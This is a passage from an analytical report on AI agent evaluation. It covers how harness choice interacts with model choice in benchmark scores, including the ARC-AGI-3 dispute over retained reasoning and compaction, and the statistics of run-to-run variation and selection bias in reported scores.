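The four models average almost the same score in both harnesses, 37.1 in Claude Code and 37.2 in Codex, but their ranking differs. GLM-5.3-Flash is a close second in one harness and last in the other. Which harness gives a model the higher score can also depend on the subject. Seed2.1 Pro did better with Codex in biology, chemistry and materials science but better with Claude Code in physics. The researchers repeated few runs, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but it is hard to explain 15-point changes in opposite directions for two models by chance.

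### Why the results can all be true

The same decomposition works for most of these studies. In the table, the shares for the medical study are those Wang and colleagues reported. The others are calculated from the average scores each group published, and they include chance variation, most of which is counted as interaction.

| Study | Models × harnesses | Model | Harness | Interaction | Repeated runs |
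|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues' grid | 3 × 3 | 3% | 87.5% | 9.5% | not separated |
| SciWorkBench | 4 × 2 | 47% | 0% | 53% | not separated |
| Harness-Bench, eight models | 8 × 7 | 31% | 28% | 41% | not separated |
| Harness-Bench, all ten models | 10 × 7 | 51% | 11% | 38% | not separated |
| Wang and colleagues | 5 × 5 | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |

The two *Harness-Bench* rows show how much the model and harness effects depend on which models are compared. *Harness-Bench* ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general office and technical tasks. Eight of the models are commercial services with fairly similar scores, and the other two, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, are smaller models run on the researchers' own machines. Among the eight, the model and harness effects are about equal, at 1.9 and 1.7 squared points. Adding the two smaller models, with the same tasks and harnesses,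 raises the effects to 27.3 and 5.9, which makes the model effect nearly five times the harness effect.

The range of models tested explains much of the disagreement between the Harbor study and the controlled grid. Harbor's models differed widely in strength, while the grid's were almost equal. If two models had exactly the same average ability, any harness effect would be larger than the model effect. The useful question is how far apart two models must be in ability before the choice of harness no longer affects which one ranks higher.

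The harnesses also varied more in some studies than in others. The grid's minimal harness lacked basic features such as retries, whereas Li and colleagues compared finished products that all manage long histories and return errors to the model. A single weak harness can account for much of the measured effect, as Nanobot does in *Harness-Bench*. Among the eight commercial models, it accounts for about three-quarters of the harness effect, and the other six harnesses have averages within 1.5 points of one another.

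Task length is a weaker explanation. Harbor's 54 benchmarks include several collections of single science questions, which leave the harness little to do and probably reduced Harbor's average harness effect. But Li and colleagues' tasks ran for hours and the harness still made little difference. This may be because the tasks came with automated scoring that showed the agent whether each attempt had worked, so it had less need of a harness to check its work. The harness's effect may depend less on task length than on how much remembering, checking and recovery the task leaves to it.

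Averaging over benchmarks can hide opposite effects, as averaging over models did in *SciWorkBench*. If a harness raises scores by 10 points on coding tasks and lowers them by 10 on web research, its average effect is zero, but a developer choosing a harness for either kind of work would see a large difference. Harbor's 0.087 is an average of this kind over 54 benchmarks.

A developer also may not be able to benefit from a large interaction between model and harness in a table of scores. *Harness-Bench* picked the best harness for each model on some tasks and tested the choice on others. Compared with using one harness for every model, this changed average scores by no more than 0.14 points, though it raised the share of tasks completed in full by about 2.5 points. Much of the apparent fit between models and harnesses in average scores may therefore be due to chance or specific to particular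 tasks.

### An experiment that could settle the dispute

To separate the model's contribution from the harness's, researchers need to run at least two models in the same two harnesses on the same tasks. Testing one model in two harnesses, as in Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 results, can measure how much that model's score differs between them, but can't show whether another model would gain as much. Testing the general claim would require a larger grid, with every model run in every harness, including those made by rival developers.

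The models should range from nearly equal to clearly unequal, so that researchers can plot the chance of a ranking reversal against the gap between two models. Zhang and colleagues say that larger model variance than harness variance in a grid of comparable models on long tasks would count against their claim. But they don't define "comparable" exactly, and they acknowledge that harnesses affect the leaderboard they used to choose their models. Researchers should therefore set a maximum gap between comparable models before collecting the results, and measure the actual gap on separate tasks and across several harnesses.

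Researchers also need a rule for choosing harnesses, since adding one very poor harness can make the harness effect arbitrarily large. They could use the released versions of the most widely used products and analyze deliberately simplified harnesses separately. They should include both short and long tasks, with and without automatic feedback, and report each group's results before averaging them. Running every combination of model and harness at least three times would help distinguish a real interaction between the two from chance.

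Such an experiment can be inexpensive. The controlled grid took 1,800 runs and cost $216, or about 12 cents a run. At that rate, running six models in six harnesses, three times on each of 100 tasks, would cost about $1,300. Longer tasks and more expensive models would cost considerably more, but Shi and colleagues spent more than $300,000 on a study that never ran one developer's models in another developer's harness.

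## A common test interface or the developer's own settings: the ARC-AGI-3 dispute

In July 2026, OpenAI objected that the official ARC-AGI-3 harness kept its model from reading its own earlier reasoning. Allowing this would be a much smaller change than swapping one company's coding product for another's.

### One plain harness for every model

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, ARC Prize gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Its two earlier benchmarks were already nearly saturated, which The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* attributes largely to scaffolding. ARC Prize expected a plain harness to make models' weaknesses easier to see and comparisons fairer.

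No frontier model scored much above 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at launch. That spring, ARC Prize measured 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% in early July, and about two weeks later Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Sol's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 puzzled OpenAI because the model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, and had finished the game Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen. Neither achievement guarantees a good score on ARC-AGI-3, since a conjecture states its goal and the internet is full of advice on Pokémon. But the mismatch gave OpenAI a reason to read the records of Sol's games, in which the model spent a long time on each action and made almost no progress.

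### What the harness discarded

Call the frame a model receives on each turn *f*, its private reasoning *r*, and its visible reply, with the move and perhaps a brief note, *m*. By the fourth turn, the official harness showed Sol this context:

prompt, *f*₁, *m*₁, *f*₂, *m*₂, *f*₃, *m*₃, *f*₄

The model's reasoning from earlier turns is missing from its input. Suppose that on turn 1 the model concludes that the blue square is the player and the striped one is a door, plans six moves to the right and two up, and replies "right". On turn 2, it receives only two pictures and the word "right", so it has to work out again what the squares are and why it was moving right, and it may reach a different answer.

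*Retained reasoning* means keeping the private reasoning in the history:

prompt, *f*₁, *r*₁, *m*₁, *f*₂, *r*₂, *m*₂, *f*₃, *r*₃, *m*₃, *f*₄

A program that calls OpenAI's models through the company's Responses API can preserve the model's reasoning between requests by sending the identifier of the previous response with each new request. OpenAI's server then restores the reasoning, so the program never needs to read it.

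The official harness also used *rolling truncation*, deleting the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. That limit left room for at most about forty full frames, so on turn 100 the model had no access to anything from before about turn 60. On the longest public level, an agent that matched the human baseline of 578 actions would finish with less than a tenth of the level still in its history. The harness might also have deleted the tutorial before a later level required what the model had learned there.

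*Compaction* replaces the oldest part of the history with a summary. If *z* summarizes turns 1 to 60, the context on turn 100 becomes

prompt, *z*, *f*₆₁, *r*₆₁, *m*₆₁, …, *f*₁₀₀

A good summary can preserve a rule like "clicking a gray tile rotates the arm" in a few words, but it can leave out a detail that matters later. Compaction also frees much of the context window. OpenAI says a nearly full window can slightly impair a model's performance, and rolling truncation keeps the window nearly full for much of a long game.

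The two settings work better together. Retained reasoning takes up space, so with truncation alone, old frames would drop out sooner. If each turn adds a frame of 4,096 tokens and 2,000 tokens of reasoning, a window of 175,000 tokens holds about 28 turns, compared with 42 without the reasoning. Compaction keeps a summary of the turns that no longer fit.

### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI ran Sol at maximum reasoning effort on the 25 public games. The model scored 13.3% with the official harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced about one-sixth as many output tokens.

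One of the games has six levels, and no frontier model on its leaderboard had got past the first. With the new settings, Sol solved all six. Under the scoring formula, an agent that completes only level 1 of a six-level game can earn at most 1/21 of the credit, or 4.8%, while one that completes every level can earn 100%. Such an improvement in a single game can therefore raise the 25-game average by up to 3.8 points, so six or seven such games could account for the whole 25-point improvement.

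The sixfold saving covers only the text the model writes. Retained reasoning also adds to the text the model rereads on every turn, and cost depends on both. When ARC Prize later counted all tokens for GPT-6 Astra, it found a saving of about half.

OpenAI says that each setting helped, but it didn't publish a score for retained reasoning without compaction, so readers can't tell how much each contributed to the gain. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome. Still, neither setting contains any information about the games, and both were already part of ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize tested Astra itself in September and found a larger gain in points on hidden games, so the effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's testing or on the public set.

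### Why 38.3% did not beat 30.2%

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* set Sol's 38.3% beside Opus 5's 30.2%. OpenAI's post gives the first figure as a result on the public games and doesn't mention Opus 5. The 30.2% comes from the semi-private games. Sol's three scores show why this matters:

| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public games | Semi-private games |
|---|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% | 7.8% |
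| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% | not reported |

The empty cell is for Sol's semi-private score, which is the one to compare with Opus 5's. OpenAI couldn't measure it because developers can't run the hidden games themselves, but the top row gives two ways to estimate it. If Sol always scored 5.5 points lower on the semi-private games than on the public ones, it would have scored about 33%, just ahead of Opus 5. If its semi-private score were always the same fraction of its public score, it would have scored about 22%, well behind Opus 5. The published results don't show which estimate is better.

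ARC Prize also allows a wide gap between scores on the two sets. When it verifies an outside system, it accepts the result if the public and semi-private scores are within 15 points of each other. By that standard, a score of 38.3% on the public games is consistent with anything from 23.3% to 53.3% on the semi-private ones.

The settings differed too. Sol used its developer's context management, while Opus 5 ran under ARC Prize's official conditions. A later Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.2, appears to gain about 16 points from Anthropic's equivalent features. Opus 5 might have gained too, so even a completed table for Sol wouldn't have shown which model was better under matching conditions.

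### ARC Prize's answer

ARC Prize first defended leaving out provider-specific settings as a way to keep comparisons fair. François Chollet, its co-founder, then conceded much of OpenAI's case. The Decoder reports that he ruled out harnesses that people build to solve the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose API settings if the provider hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and offered them to every API user. Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when providers use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

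He also said that ARC Prize and OpenAI had repeatedly discussed how best to test OpenAI's models, especially with compaction. So the official score resulted partly from an unsolved practical problem, as well as from a principle about fairness.

In September, ARC Prize published Astra's results with both the Standard harness and the Provider Adapter, which turns on the two features OpenAI had asked for, and said it would report both conditions from then on. The adapter raised Astra's best score from 62.7% to 99.9% and made runs about 3.66 times faster across public and semi-private games and all effort settings.

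The September Standard harness may differ from the one Sol used in July. ARC Prize says a model now keeps its notes throughout a game, whereas OpenAI described a harness that eventually deleted old messages, including the model's replies. ARC Prize doesn't say in its announcement whether it changed the harness in between. If it did, part of the rise from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% came from better note-keeping.

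OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the score as 99.9% and described the benchmark as saturated. Some press coverage took the opposite view, including The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, which attributes 62.7% to the benchmark's own software and 99.9% to OpenAI's. But ARC Prize ran both tests and lists the adapter as one of its two official conditions. The headline also goes too far, because Astra chose every move in both runs and the adapter gave it no rules, hints or tools. The adapter changed how much Astra could use of its own earlier work.

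### How the leader changes

The harness still affects newer models' scores. In the table below, the Standard scores for the last three models come from Faisal's report on the results ARC Prize released on December 4.

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% (harness inferred) | 16.5 |
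| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

ARC Prize's *Results*, the organization's table of scores across all its benchmarks, confirms the higher figure for each model, but its single ARC-AGI-3 column doesn't name the harness. For both versions of Astra and for Argon, the figure matches the Provider Adapter result. Fable's 97.72% almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter condition too, but this is an inference from how far it exceeds Fable's Standard score.

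Fable leads by 10.9 points with the Standard harness, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads by 2.3 points with the Provider Adapter. The model effect, which is half the difference between the two models' averages, is about 2.2 points. The interaction between model and harness is about 3.3 points, large enough to reverse the models' order. This calculation treats the Provider Adapter as a single harness, although each company's version uses that company's own features.

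GPT-6.2's lead amounts to little more than one of the 55 hidden games, while Fable's amounts to six. With the adapters, all four models score within 2.5 points of the maximum or each other, which leaves almost no room to rank them. With the Standard harness, their scores span more than 31 points. Because scores have a maximum, Fable could have gained at most 18.8 points from its adapter, so its small improvement doesn't show that Anthropic's context management is worse than Google's.

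ARC Prize's table puts scores from different harnesses in a single column, which makes some comparisons misleading. It lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, an increase of 92 points in four months. The lower score comes from the original official harness and the higher one from a provider adapter. GPT-6.2 scored 70.3% with the Standard harness, so about 30 points of the apparent increase depend on the change of harness. The table also lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72.44%. If that is a Standard score, Sonnet 5.5 did better than GPT-6.2 under the same condition, but if it is an adapter score, Sonnet 5.5 is far behind. ARC Prize promises in its testing policy to label the harness for each result, and it should do so in this table.

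### The case for a common interface

The argument for testing every model through the same plain interface has three premises: a comparison is fair only under equal conditions, a model shouldn't get credit for work that human engineers did, and a general system ought to cope with a plain interface. ARC Prize concludes that models should be compared by their Standard scores.

Identical test code can treat two models differently. According to The Decoder, the July dispute centered on whether ARC Prize had used an older style of OpenAI interface that lacked features already available in Anthropic's. If so, the harness sent both companies the same kind of request but got more of one model's abilities in return. Even a neutral interface affects models unequally. Argon loses nearly 48 points without its adapter, and Fable loses about 16.

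A defender of the Standard harness can reply that every test favors some abilities. An exam without calculators is harder for people who rely on them, and the examiner may want to measure that difference. Provider settings also create inequalities, because a developer with no compaction service can give its model less support. The tester also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter carries from one request to the next, whereas everything the model carries forward in the Standard harness is visible.

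The evidence for the premise about human engineering comes from an early test of a harness built at Duke University. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* reports that this harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game tr87 but left it at 0% on another game. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* gives the starting score as 0.25%, which doesn't affect the argument. The 97.1% score shows that Opus could read the grids well enough to win, so the text format didn't cause its earlier failure. The zero on the second game suggests that the harness helped in a way specific to tr87. If ARC Prize had reported only the tr87 result, readers would have credited Opus with an ability to learn new games that it didn't have.

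Two games are a small sample, and a model that can't make any progress on a game may not benefit from even the best harness. But testing a harness on games its designers haven't studied is a good method, because a harness that contains the designers' solution will help only on the games they knew. Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test, since they added 37 points to Astra's score across 55 hidden games. The premise therefore counts against harnesses like Duke's much more than against the settings OpenAI wanted.

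Chollet draws roughly the same distinction, but some systems are hard to place. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one such agent, which Frieder entered in the ARC Prize competition. It runs an open model on one graphics processor and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts, which survive when the context window fills up. These files do much the same job as compaction. Under Chollet's rule, such a memory is a fair setting if a provider builds it into its API, but engineering for the benchmark if an entrant builds it for these games.

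Frieder's best entry scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. That isn't comparable with Astra's 62.7%, because the tests differ, but it shows how far engineering can take a model small enough to run on one machine. Frieder credits many complementary choices, including training and the agent's design. ARC Prize wanted its plain harness to keep people from mistaking a score like this for a measure of the underlying model.

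The remaining premise, that a general system should cope, has gained support since July. ARC Prize says an artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, and models have been getting better at this. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two colored mechanisms. Opus 5 had also translated the games into algebra. A model that writes notes like these loses less when the harness discards its reasoning.

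This also means that the Standard score combines two abilities, learning a game and choosing what to write down about it. Argon solved almost everything when it could draw on its earlier reasoning, so its Standard score of 49.8% badly understates how well it learns unfamiliar games. Good note-taking is still worth testing, for example because agents often have to hand unfinished work to other agents.

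### The case for provider settings

OpenAI argues that comparisons between models should use the production settings. In training, its models reason privately before each reply or tool call, the reasoning stays in the conversation, and a summary replaces the older material when the conversation gets too long. ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. In OpenAI's view, a harness that removes these features tests a model under conditions it wasn't trained for and its users don't encounter.

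The facts about training seem right, and they explain why the settings have such a large effect, but it doesn't follow that they should determine the test conditions. Developers choose how to train their models, and a model that works only with one company's memory system is more fragile than one that works with any. Fable's 81.2% with the Standard harness is useful information about robustness that a comparison based only on production settings would leave out.

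The claim that nobody uses a model without these features is also too strong. OpenAI says it had seen another evaluator use a generic harness that dropped reasoning, and it advises developers to use the Responses API instead of its "legacy" Chat Completions API. That advice would be unnecessary if everyone had already switched. A company whose software still discards reasoning between requests will get a score closer to the Standard result.

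For most users of ChatGPT or Codex, though, OpenAI's premise holds, and it supports including more than the Provider Adapter. Codex also lets a model write and run programs, which ARC Prize's two official conditions don't allow. If realism were the only aim, the test should allow that too, and it would be hard to justify excluding a better harness from another company. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* reports 95.35% with its own harness for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Some limit is necessary, and a tester can at least check what the provider offers to everyone.

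ARC Prize tried Astra with code in a harness called PRO-LONG. In the maze-like game tu93, Astra began with a route-finding program, added rules for combat, then modeled the moving patrols and checked its predictions against what happened in the game.

The case for the Standard harness is weaker when models are compared with people. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize tries to replicate exactly the same procedure for people and machines when scoring them. The human testers couldn't take notes, but they could remember what they had been thinking one move earlier. A model can't do this under the Standard harness, while PRO-LONG gives it programming tools that no tester had. Of the three, the Provider Adapter comes closest to the conditions behind the human baseline, so it is the better choice for comparing Astra with people, even though the Standard harness is more useful for telling models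 apart.

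## Chance variation and how large a difference must be

Claude Fable 5.2's 10.9-point lead over GPT-6.2 Astra with the Standard harness comes from one run of each model. If ARC Prize repeated both runs with the same settings, both scores would probably change, and a reader needs to know by how much to judge the lead.

### Why identical runs differ

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then draws one at random. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is, and at temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token. Two runs can still differ at temperature zero, because a server's rounding errors depend on its hardware and on the other requests it is handling, and a tiny error can change which of two nearly tied tokens has the higher probability.

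In an agent's run, one changed token can affect everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs at temperature zero in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens of its replies were identical, then the wording and the first command differed slightly. In one run the model searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

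This pair comes from a collection of 60,000 runs that the researchers published in February 2026. They tested Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained further for coding (DeepSWE-preview), and Mistral's larger coding model, Devstral 2. Each model ran in two harnesses, the minimal nano-agent and the more elaborate R2E-Gym, at temperature zero and at a recommended temperature. The researchers ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

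The best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Setting the temperature to zero, which a tester might do to make scores repeatable, never reduced the standard deviation and sometimes increased it. It also cut DeepSWE-preview's average score in nano-agent from 31.4% to 20.4%.

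Scores on a single task can vary far more. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 three times on a personnel-management task, resetting the software to the same state each time. The model earned 0%, 21% and 68% of the credit. Results on other tasks hardly vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran a coding agent five times on each of 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time, and had mixed results on the other 16.

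### Luck with tasks and luck with attempts

A score can be too high because the benchmark happens to contain tasks that suit the agent, or because the agent's attempts happened to go well. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two. If each of *n* tasks gets *K* attempts,

variance of the score = (task variance + attempt variance / *K*) / *n*

Task variance measures how much the agent's chance of success differs between tasks. Attempt variance measures how much results vary between attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. Running more attempts per task reduces only attempt variance's contribution to the uncertainty in the average score, while adding tasks reduces both contributions.

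Even perfectly repeatable scores don't show that a benchmark has measured an agent's general ability precisely. For example, two agents might each solve 70% of tasks on average, but one always solves the same 70% and fails the rest, while the other has a 70% chance of solving each task. On a fixed set of 500 tasks, the first agent gets the same score on every run, and the second agent's score has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. If the tester drew 500 new tasks for each run, both agents' scores would vary by that much.

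Real agents fall in between. DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% in R2E-Gym, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. A score of 34.4% on 500 tasks has a total uncertainty of about 2.1 points from both sources, so attempts account for (1.5/2.1)², or about half, of the total variance.

A tester can ignore luck in the choice of tasks only if the tasks in the benchmark are the only ones that matter. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticizes the original Terminal-Bench paper for confidence intervals that included only variation between attempts. The benchmark had fewer than 100 tasks, so luck in choosing them could have been considerable.

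### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Three measures summarize repeated attempts. *pass@1* is the chance that one attempt succeeds, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. For independent attempts that each have a 70% chance,

pass@3 = 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%

pass^3 = 0.7³ = 34.3%

For someone who will run the agent once per task, pass@1 is the relevant measure. pass@k suits work where failures do little harm and are easy to recognize, such as code with good tests, because the user can retry until an attempt passes. pass^k suits work that has to go right every time without supervision, such as issuing refunds.

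On a benchmark, the tester calculates each measure for every task and then averages over the tasks. The overall success rate doesn't determine the other two measures. The steady agent above scores 70% on all three, while the erratic one scores 70%, 97.3% and 34.3%. DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. If its chance of success had been 34.4% on every task, pass@5 would have been 88% and pass^5 only 0.5%, so the tasks must have differed greatly in difficulty for this agent.

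To estimate these measures from *m* recorded attempts at a task, of which *c* succeeded, a tester considers every possible group of *k* attempts:

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

Here C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Ten attempts contain 120 groups of three. With seven successes, one group contains only failures and 35 contain only successes, so the estimates are 99.2% and 29.2%. They differ from 97.3% and 34.3% because the true chance may not be exactly 70%. Over many sets of ten attempts, the estimates average to the right values.

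### Intraclass correlation

The *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC, is the share of the variance that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + attempt variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is 1 for an agent that always passes some questions and always fails the others, and 0 for an agent that is equally likely to pass any question. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it with 64 attempts per question on GAIA, a set of questions that require tools and several steps of reasoning, and on FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. On GAIA's hardest level, the ICC was 0.30 for GPT-4o with web search and 0.63 for GPT-5 with web search.

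One study found that the ICC estimate settles after 8 to 16 attempts per question on structured tasks and needs at least 32 on complex reasoning. These counts apply to measuring consistency, and telling two agents apart can take more or fewer attempts.

Mustahsan and colleagues also read GPT-5's higher ICC as a sign that it was more consistent than GPT-4o, but their figures imply that its individual attempts were less consistent. On the hardest level, its attempt variance was about 0.094, compared with 0.043 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered only 6.6% of the questions correctly, so it was consistently wrong on most of them and its task variance was tiny, which lowered its ICC. The ICC should therefore be reported with both variances, and the paper does recommend reporting the attempt variance alongside it.

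ICC can also compare settings of an agent instead of tasks. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied an agent's instructions, reasoning, time limit and model on four scientific tasks, with five runs of every combination. In 42% of cases, the same combination finished the task in some runs but not in others. Among runs that made a genuine attempt, differences between combinations explained 46% of the variance in scores, which is the reliability of a single run. The reliability of an average of *k* runs is

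*k* × ICC / (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC)

or 81% for five runs, in line with the researchers' advice to use about five.

### How many runs a comparison needs

A small difference takes many more runs to detect than a large one. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each agent needs roughly

runs = 16 × (standard deviation between runs / difference)²

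The SWE-bench runs typically have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so detecting a 2-point difference takes 9 runs of each agent and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) did a similar calculation for methods that let agents improve their own harnesses. The median margin in nine earlier papers was 3.4 points, and detecting a margin that small on Terminal-Bench 2.1 would take 23 runs of each method.

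Comparisons on a single task can be harder still. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each pairing of model and harness 52 times. When they compared averages of three runs, the weaker of two pairings came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Confirming the differences they observed between harnesses would take about 39 to 113 runs of each harness. Switching to a larger model had a clearer effect, at seven standard errors, but the smaller model would still have come out ahead in 28% of comparisons between single runs.

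All of these run counts treat the tasks as fixed. No number of repeats can show whether a lead would hold on different tasks.

### How large a lead must be

The *standard error* of a score is the typical size of its error from chance. For an agent that solves 70% of 500 pass-or-fail tasks in one run, it is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 500) = 2.05 points

If two agents with similar scores each attempt a separate set of 500 tasks, and each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, the difference between the scores has a standard error of √2 × 2.05, or 2.9 points. To be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, a lead must exceed 1.96 of these standard errors, or 5.7 points.

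Agents usually attempt the same tasks, which allows a *paired comparison*. The tester subtracts one agent's result from the other's on each task and calculates the standard error of these differences. Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, contribute a difference of zero, which cancels much of the chance variation from task difficulty. Suppose that, of 500 tasks, agents A and B both solve 310, A alone solves 60, B alone solves 40, and both fail 90. A leads by 74% to 70%, and the paired standard error is 2.0 points, so the 4-point lead just reaches the 95% standard. If A alone had solved 25 tasks and B alone 5, the lead would be the same but the standard error would be only 1.1 points.

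Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one score. Readers who have only the overall results can therefore use the standard error of one score as a quick estimate of the paired standard error.

Repeating the runs also helps, because averaging over attempts reduces the effect of luck. The table assumes that both agents score near 70%, that they agree with each other about as much as usual, and that variation between attempts causes two-thirds of the paired variance. Each cell gives the standard error, followed by the lead an agent needs to meet the 95% standard.

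| Comparison | 500 tasks | 55 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, one run each | 2.9 (5.7) | 8.7 (17.1) |
| Same tasks, paired, one run each | 2.0 (4.0) | 6.2 (12.1) |
| Same tasks, paired, five runs each | 1.4 (2.7) | 4.2 (8.3) |
| Same tasks, paired, unlimited runs | 1.2 (2.3) | 3.6 (7.0) |

With 55 tasks, the threshold is still 7 points even if each task is repeated without limit. An agent whose true lead equals the threshold will pass the test only about half the time. For the test to detect a lead four times out of five, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 17 points for a single paired run on 55 tasks.

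Counting ten attempts at each of 500 tasks as 5,000 independent results makes a score look more precise than it is. For a 70% score, this gives a standard error of 0.65 percentage points. If half of the variance comes from differences between attempts at the same task and the rest from differences between tasks, the correct figure is about 1.5 points. Treating related tasks, such as several bugs in one program, as independent also overstates precision. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test.

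Paired results also show which tasks a lead comes from. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a comparison on five coding tasks in which one configuration led by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 0.300 advantage on one task accounted for the entire lead. After three runs of each configuration, the difference on that task was zero and the overall lead was 0.0035, too small to distinguish from chance.

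### Keeping the best run

A developer who runs a benchmark several times and publishes the highest score will overstate the agent's ability, even if every run is genuine. For example, if an agent averages 70% and its scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of several scores will usually be above 70%.

| Runs made | Expected best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% |
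| 3 | 71.3% |
| 5 | 71.7% |
| 10 | 72.3% |

A developer who publishes the best of ten runs would therefore lead an equally good rival who publishes a single run by 2.3 points on average. The gap was similar in the SWE-bench data, where Qwen3-32B in R2E-Gym averaged 23.9% at its recommended temperature and scored 26.4% in its best run. The effect is larger on a smaller benchmark. With 55 tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would be about 4.5 points, and the best of five runs would score more than 5 points above the mean on average.

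Keeping the better of two results on each task inflates the score much more. The erratic agent from earlier would score 91%, which is a legitimate pass@2, but it is misleading to compare it with other agents' pass@1.

Choosing the best of several attempts can still be good practice for a user. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that keeping the best of three programs improved the typical result, measured on a million flights that were not used to make the choice. Before choosing, they rejected 10 of the 312 runs for breaking the data rules. These included the seven highest-scoring runs, so picking by score alone would have favored runs that broke the rules.

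### ARC Prize's single run

ARC Prize states in its testing policy that "a single run is used, we do not average scores across runs." It gives no reason for this rule, but the sentence before it sets the $10,000 limit per run. Elsewhere in the policy, ARC Prize cites cost, staff capacity and the exposure of hidden tasks as reasons for not testing every model. Cost is also a strong argument against repeating runs, since five runs of GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort with the Standard harness would cost about $130,000. Exposure is a weaker argument, because repeat runs would send the same games to a company that has already received them.

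Allowing only one run also prevents anyone from picking the best of several. But ARC Prize runs many models at several reasoning efforts, and reporting the highest score in a headline brings back some of the selection bias. Astra's 99.9%, for example, was the highest of six Provider Adapter results, which averaged 98.3%.

A single run is enough to detect a large gap. Claude Opus 5's 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% are about three standard errors apart, even without pairing scores by game. Fable's 10.9-point lead is less certain. Treating each game as pass-or-fail, which can only overstate the uncertainty, gives a standard error of up to 8.1 points without pairing. If the two models' scores on individual games have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces this to 5.8 points, and the lead is 1.9 standard errors, just short of the 95% confidence threshold. Fable is probably the better model under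 that condition, but the published totals aren't enough to confirm it.

GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.3-point lead with the Provider Adapter is much weaker evidence. The standard-error formula doesn't work at a score of 100%, where it gives zero uncertainty. But an agent that fails 5% of games on average would still clear all 55 about 6% of the time, so the two models could easily be equally good.

*Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs run faster, found that some rankings changed between repeated runs. Across three rounds with eight agents, the same agents came first, second and last each time, but those in third and fourth place swapped, and those in fifth to seventh changed order.

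ARC Prize could roughly estimate how much scores vary between attempts at the same game without repeating whole runs. Four extra attempts at each of ten hidden games would cost about $19,000 at Astra's average Standard price per game, less than one more full run. ARC Prize could also publish every model's score on each hidden game, using code names for the games, which would allow paired comparisons between models without revealing the games.

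## Whether a recorded success is a real one

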